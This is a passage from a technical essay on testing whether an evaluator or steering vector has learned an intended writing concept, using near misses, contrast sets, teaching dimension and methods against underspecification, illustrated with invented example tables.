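3. Ask the chooser whether each text belongs with the exemplars, without pointing out what has changed.
4. Give the same texts to the evaluator and compare its scores with the chooser's verdicts.
5. Steer the model on prompts that don't call for the listed features, and count how often each one appears with and without the vector.

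### Four near misses for fifteen candidates

Suppose that the chooser has understated loss in mind, and that the candidates are the 15 combinations of short sentences, understated loss, the sea and the first person. Changing one feature of the note about the boat at a time gives four near misses:

| Missing feature | Text | Chooser's verdict | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | I sold the boat on Tuesday for rather less than I had hoped, on a morning when the sea stayed flat from breakfast until noon. | Belongs | 7 |
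| The sea | I sold the piano on Tuesday. It went for less than I hoped. The street was quiet all morning. | Belongs | 3 |
| First person | She sold the boat on Tuesday. It went for less than she hoped. The sea was flat all morning. | Belongs | 1 |
| Understatement | I sold the boat on Tuesday. It broke my heart. I wept by the sea all morning. | Doesn't belong | 1 |

If the chooser rejects the note about the piano, the concept requires the sea; otherwise it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to the other features. Each of the 15 combinations would produce a different pattern of verdicts, so the four texts identify the right one.

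Four yes-or-no verdicts can form 16 patterns, and some combination of the features predicts each one except acceptance of all four texts. After three acceptances, "understates a loss" is the only candidate left, and it predicts that the chooser will reject the text about weeping. If the chooser accepts that text too, the researcher has to add candidates to the list. The concept might be "has at least three of the four features", or it might depend on something else that all four texts share, such as the absence of whoever used to share the boat. A text that lacks two of the features but still leaves that person out would separate these two rules.

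### How few verdicts are enough

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied how many labelled examples a helpful teacher needs to identify a concept. The teaching dimension of a set of concepts $C$ is the number needed for the hardest concept in the set:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min \{\, |T| : c \text{ is the only concept in } C \text{ that fits } T \,\}$$

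Here $T$ is a set of examples labeled according to $c$. The teaching dimension of the 15 combinations is 4. To teach the combination of all four features, a teacher has to include every near miss. Only the text without the sea rules out the combination of the other three features, and the same holds for the text missing each of the other features.

Some concepts can be taught with fewer texts than a researcher needs to identify them. A teacher who knows that the concept is understated loss needs only one text, which understates a loss in long sentences, in the third person and far from the sea. Once the learner knows that this text belongs, only that concept fits. But a researcher who doesn't know the concept would usually learn little by asking about this text, because the chooser would reject it under 14 of the 15 candidates. Three verdicts can form only eight patterns, too few to separate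 all 15 candidates, so the four near misses are the shortest test guaranteed to work.

The guarantee depends on which rules are on the list. If the rules may also use "or" and "not", a researcher needs a verdict on each of the 15 types of text that differ from the notes, because knowing the verdict on one type doesn't help predict the verdict on another.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, show how to choose the next question when the answer is unknown. Suppose that $N$ candidates are equally likely and that $N_a$ of them remain after answer $a$. The expected gain in information from a question is

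$$\log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{N_a}{N} \log_2 N_a$$

The gain from a yes-or-no question is greatest when the answers split the candidates in half. A near miss fits seven of the 15 combinations and doesn't fit the other eight, so it gives 0.997 bits, almost the maximum of 1. A text that lacks two features gives 0.72 bits, and one that lacks three gives 0.35.

Kobalczyk and colleagues treat the candidates as equally likely because they don't want to rely on a language model's guess about what the user wants. Equal weights are a sensible default here too, since the model's bias may be the source of the error. A researcher with good independent evidence about which candidates are more likely could instead choose texts that divide the candidates into groups of equal total probability.

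### Testing the evaluator

An evaluator can read the near misses directly. Suppose that a researcher writes ten new notes with all four features and four near misses for each. The evaluator has learned "short sentences" and gives these invented average scores out of 100:

| Text | Chooser's verdict | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| All four features | Belongs | 91 |
| Long sentences | Belongs | 24 |
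| No sea | Belongs | 90 |
| No first person | Belongs | 88 |
| No understatement | Doesn't belong | 89 |

The score falls only when the sentences become long. If a score above 50 counts as acceptance, the evaluator's verdict matches the chooser's on three of the five kinds of text, an accuracy of 60%. The evaluator could have reached 100% on an ordinary test made up of more of the writer's notes and some generic texts.

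Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made tests of this kind for ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They slightly changed items from each test set, usually so that the correct answer changed. A contrast set groups several such changes around one item. Linguists have long used the same idea in minimal pairs, two words that differ by one sound and have different meanings. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right, including the original. The evaluator of short sentences has a consistency of zero if each of its scores is close to the average for the kind of text being scored.

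The models of the time did worse on every contrast set than on the original test, by 4.6 to 25.7 percentage points. On film reviews, their accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the altered ones, so the alterations hadn't made the reviews harder to judge. Another task was to decide whether a phrase belonged with a verb or a noun. In "demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase starting with "with" belongs with "demanded", but in "demanded talks with local US commanders", it belongs with "talks". The program's consistency on this task was only 17.3%, which shows that it mostly gave the same answer whatever the phrase meant.

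For most of the datasets, each change took one to three minutes to write. At that rate, the forty near misses for the ten new notes would take about an hour or two, although removing understatement without changing anything else may take longer than replacing one word.

A test also needs changes that should leave the verdict the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) includes about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. An automated process drew the pairs from four public collections, and labels based on rules developed with experts record whether the information affects what a correct response needs. For the eight notes, only the chooser's verdicts can show which changes should matter.

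### Testing the vector

A steering vector can't classify a text, but the model's output shows which features the vector adds. The prompts should make these features easy to tell apart. If a prompt asks for a note about a harbour, the model will mention the sea with or without steering. A better prompt asks for a note about a tax form that reached the office too late for a refund. The note can understate or dramatise the missed refund, and the topic gives no reason to mention the sea.

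Suppose that the vector has learned "the sea". The researcher generates 100 notes with it and 100 without it, and finds these invented rates:

| Feature | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 22% | 25% |
| Understated loss | 8% | 7% |
| The sea | 1% | 68% |
| First person | 61% | 63% |

The increase for the sea is far too large to be chance. The increase of 3 points for short sentences could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. If the evaluator gives about 90 to notes with short sentences and 24 to the rest, the average score rises only from 39 to 41. A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the vector had almost no effect, although it changed the content of two-thirds of the notes. A perfect evaluator wouldn't have helped much either, because the notes rarely understate the loss.

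A program can count first-person pronouns and words per sentence. A person or a judge has to assess understatement, preferably without knowing which notes came from the steered model. Judging a named feature like this is easier than judging "writing like this". The researcher should also use several prompts, since the same vector can affect each one differently.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) separates two simple tasks with prompts that mix examples of giving a word's antonym with examples of translating it into French. Without steering, the model translates. Function vectors for antonyms shifted the answer most when they were built from prompts in the same English format as the test. Vectors built from French prompts could produce the antonym in French, and vectors built from multiple-choice questions could reproduce that format. These vectors therefore carried features of their examples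 as well as the concept. Vectors from attention heads that represent a concept similarly in different formats had smaller effects, but these varied less across formats.

### Models with the same test score

Ordinary held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so features that occur together in one usually occur together in the other. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models that score almost the same on such data can differ much more on other inputs. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in random seed. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times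 as large.

The wider spread shows that the training data and the standard test left the copies' behaviour on pixelated images largely undetermined. The lower average is less informative, because it could just mean that pixelated images are harder. A copy's standard score also didn't reliably predict how well it handled altered images.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". Across professions, the difference between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the version. Versions that performed almost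 equally well on the standard test therefore differed greatly in how much they relied on gender.

A simple epidemic model shows why. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average length of an infection in days. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten-day infections and a rate of 0.7 with two-day infections both give growth of 0.2 a day, so data from the first weeks can't distinguish them. But by the standard formula, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the ten-day disease, compared with about 5% for the two-day disease.

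### Training models to disagree

Two methods from 2022 deliberately search for different models instead of relying on changes in the random seed to produce them by chance. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents one of these methods, DivDis, and illustrates it with cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds would both fit all the photographs. The label of a single photograph of a cow in a desert would show which is right.

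DivDis trains one network with several output heads. Training fits each head to the labelled data and pushes the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled images towards statistical independence. It aims for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same features. The researchers then obtain labels for the images on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

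In one test, every waterbird in the training images appeared against water and every landbird against land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of independently trained models. With four labels from the new images, it also did better than two other methods did with 128. On a less extreme test with photographs of celebrities, however, a rival method reached 81.1% and DivDis 55.0% when researchers tuned both for the hardest group.

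Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, used images made of four tiles, two showing digits, one a vehicle and one a piece of clothing. During training, any one of the tiles was enough to predict the label. In each of four tests, only one tile still predicted it. An ordinary network scored 99.8% on the test where that tile showed the simpler digits and about 50%, which is chance, on the other three. It had learned one of at least four rules that fit the training data, and a standard test would not have revealed the others.

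Teney and colleagues trained eight networks together and required each to respond to different changes in the image. Many of the resulting rules relied on a few isolated pixels, so they also required the networks to respond to changes that occur in realistic images. After further training, they combined the best networks, and average accuracy over the four tests reached 85.4%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary training and 85.5% for networks trained directly on the test conditions. These figures depend on already knowing which network to use for each test, so they show that the method can find the candidates but not that it can choose between them.

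*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor co-written by Teney, found the same ambiguity in models that adapt to new images without labels. Such a model adjusts itself until its predictions become more confident. Across five random seeds, one method reached almost the same final uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but its accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The paper's remedy is to keep several adapted versions and combine their predictions. This is useful when nobody can supply a label, but the chooser does not have an average of "the sea" and "understated loss" in mind.

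DivDis suggests a better approach for the eight notes. A researcher could train several evaluators that all accept the notes but disagree on new texts, then show the chooser the texts on which they disagree most. The chooser would only have to recognise the target, not name the feature that defines it. The same method could work for steering, using several vectors built from the same notes but different contrast sets. But the image studies used large labelled datasets, and neither tested whether eight texts are enough.

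### Automated searches for separating inputs

Researchers now use language models to find candidates and test cases for evaluators. Much of this work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found persistent biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. The reward models also favoured the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers. These features belong on the list of candidates for any evaluator, even if the exemplars don't suggest them.

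*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for such features automatically. In one experiment, it started with 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model and proposed reasons for each preference. It kept the reasons that passed tests on altered answers and combined them into six suspicious patterns, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. These patterns are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes near misses easier to write. Further training on data based on the patterns made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues.

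A search can also use the evaluator's own scores to find its mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) looks for good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. It uses the reward model to guide the search because different reward models make different mistakes. Gardner and colleagues advise against this when building a general test, since cases found with one model may reflect only that model's peculiarities. A targeted search is a good way to find faults in one evaluator, but a fair comparison of several evaluators needs cases that don't depend on any of them.

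Automated searches become less productive as the obvious cases run out. When Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5 alternate between finding counterexamples to a definition and repairing it, 69% of the counterexamples to the original definition were valid. In rounds six to ten, 17% to 30% were valid. Opus also judged validity, and it was more lenient than people, so the true rates are probably lower. In longer runs with other models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. For the eight notes, a short search followed by the chooser's verdicts therefore looks more useful than a long exchange between models.

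### Concepts missing from the list

A list of candidate concepts is never complete, and asking a model for several interpretations may not reveal what is missing, because a model can give the same interpretation every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compares programs that models wrote from complete and incomplete instructions. The incomplete instructions made the programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, but on many tasks the programs still followed a single interpretation. So agreement between samples is not evidence that the examples allow only one interpretation.

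Near misses can also lead to the wrong concept without anyone noticing. Suppose the chooser wants notes that understate a loss and don't mention whoever used to share the boat. None of the four near misses mentions that person, so the verdicts are the same as they would be for "understates a loss" alone. The mistake shows up only when a steered note mentions the person, for example by saying that Anna would have got a better price.

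Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model has the wrong boundary but can't confirm that it has the right one. The chooser should therefore also read texts that nobody designed to test a particular feature. If the surviving candidate correctly predicts the chooser's verdict on each of 30 texts drawn at random from those the system will have to handle, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 10% of such texts, though this doesn't apply to other kinds of text.

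Unplanned comparisons can also reveal unlisted features of the vector. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, a judge first names the main difference between steered and unsteered answers. The paper then tests this description by steering on new instructions and scoring how well each answer fits it, from 0 to 2, and discards descriptions that average 1 or less. This check guards against accepting a plausible description of a difference that arose by chance, but it can't show that the description is complete.

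### Test inputs far from ordinary use

A prompt about a tax form may be so unlike the exemplars that the vector disrupts the writing instead of expressing its concept. Broken text often comes in fragments, so a researcher who counts words per sentence might wrongly conclude that the vector represents "short sentences". To check for this, the researcher can add random vectors of the same length at the same strength. If they also shorten the sentences, the effect isn't specific to the steering vector. The researcher can also lower the strength until the text is fluent and see whether the sentences are still short.

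The isolated pixels in Teney and colleagues' experiment show a similar danger for evaluators. Two evaluators may disagree about strings of random words but agree on everything a person would write, in which case their disagreement doesn't matter to someone who wants more notes.

Results on unusual inputs may also apply only to those inputs. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, copies that did well on one kind of altered image weren't reliably better on another. Teney and colleagues tested classifiers of tissue images on two new sources of hospital data, and the best classifier on one was usually not the best on the other. So a vector that passes with tax forms could still fail with birthday cards. If the chooser wants notes about everyday life, the test prompts should cover the everyday subjects they will request.

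### Uncertain and mistaken verdicts

The argument about rule-following suggests that the chooser may have no settled opinion about some texts, so the chooser must be able to answer "I can't say". If the chooser gives that answer for the note about the piano and the other three verdicts in the table, the only remaining candidates are "understates a loss" and "understates a loss and mentions the sea". An evaluator with either concept agrees with everything the chooser has decided. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat such answers as random noise, but suggest that other methods could avoid questions likely to produce them. For exemplars, it is better to record these answers so that those texts don't count for or against a vector or an evaluator.

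Mistaken verdicts are a greater problem for the four-text test. Because 15 of the 16 possible patterns of verdicts each match a combination, a single mistake almost always produces the pattern of another concept and goes unnoticed. If the chooser misjudges 10% of texts, independently, the test finds the right combination only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). Using five near misses for each feature and taking a majority vote raises this to about 97%.

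Using several texts to test each feature also reduces the effect of accidental changes. Replacing the boat with a piano removes the sea, but a chooser might reject the new note because pianos seem too grand. If they accept the other four notes that leave out the sea, the piano was probably the reason for the rejection. The researcher can also show the chooser some of the texts again on another day to see whether any verdicts change.

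### Cases used for both repair and testing

The chooser's verdicts can help repair the vector. Adding the note about the piano to the exemplars rules out every combination that requires the sea but hardly changes their average. If the contrast texts never mention the sea, its weight in a difference of means falls only from 1 to 8/9.

Rejected near misses are more useful as contrast texts. They share every listed feature of the notes except understatement, so the other three features should cancel out. The contrast notes should vary in how they fail to understate a loss. If they all describe weeping, the new vector may mainly steer the model away from mentioning tears.

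Once a text has shaped the exemplars, the contrast set or the evaluator, success on it is no longer independent evidence. Choosing among many versions by their results on the same texts also weakens the evidence. An evaluator that answers at random has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the chooser on all four near misses, so a researcher who tries 20 such evaluators has a 72% chance of finding at least one that passes.

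The researcher should therefore divide the near misses into two groups before using any of them, and the two groups should start from different notes. One group is for finding and repairing faults, and the other is for a single final test. Gardner and colleagues also warn that looking at a model's outputs while writing test cases biases the cases towards that model's errors, so the final group should be ready before anyone sees what the repaired vector produces.
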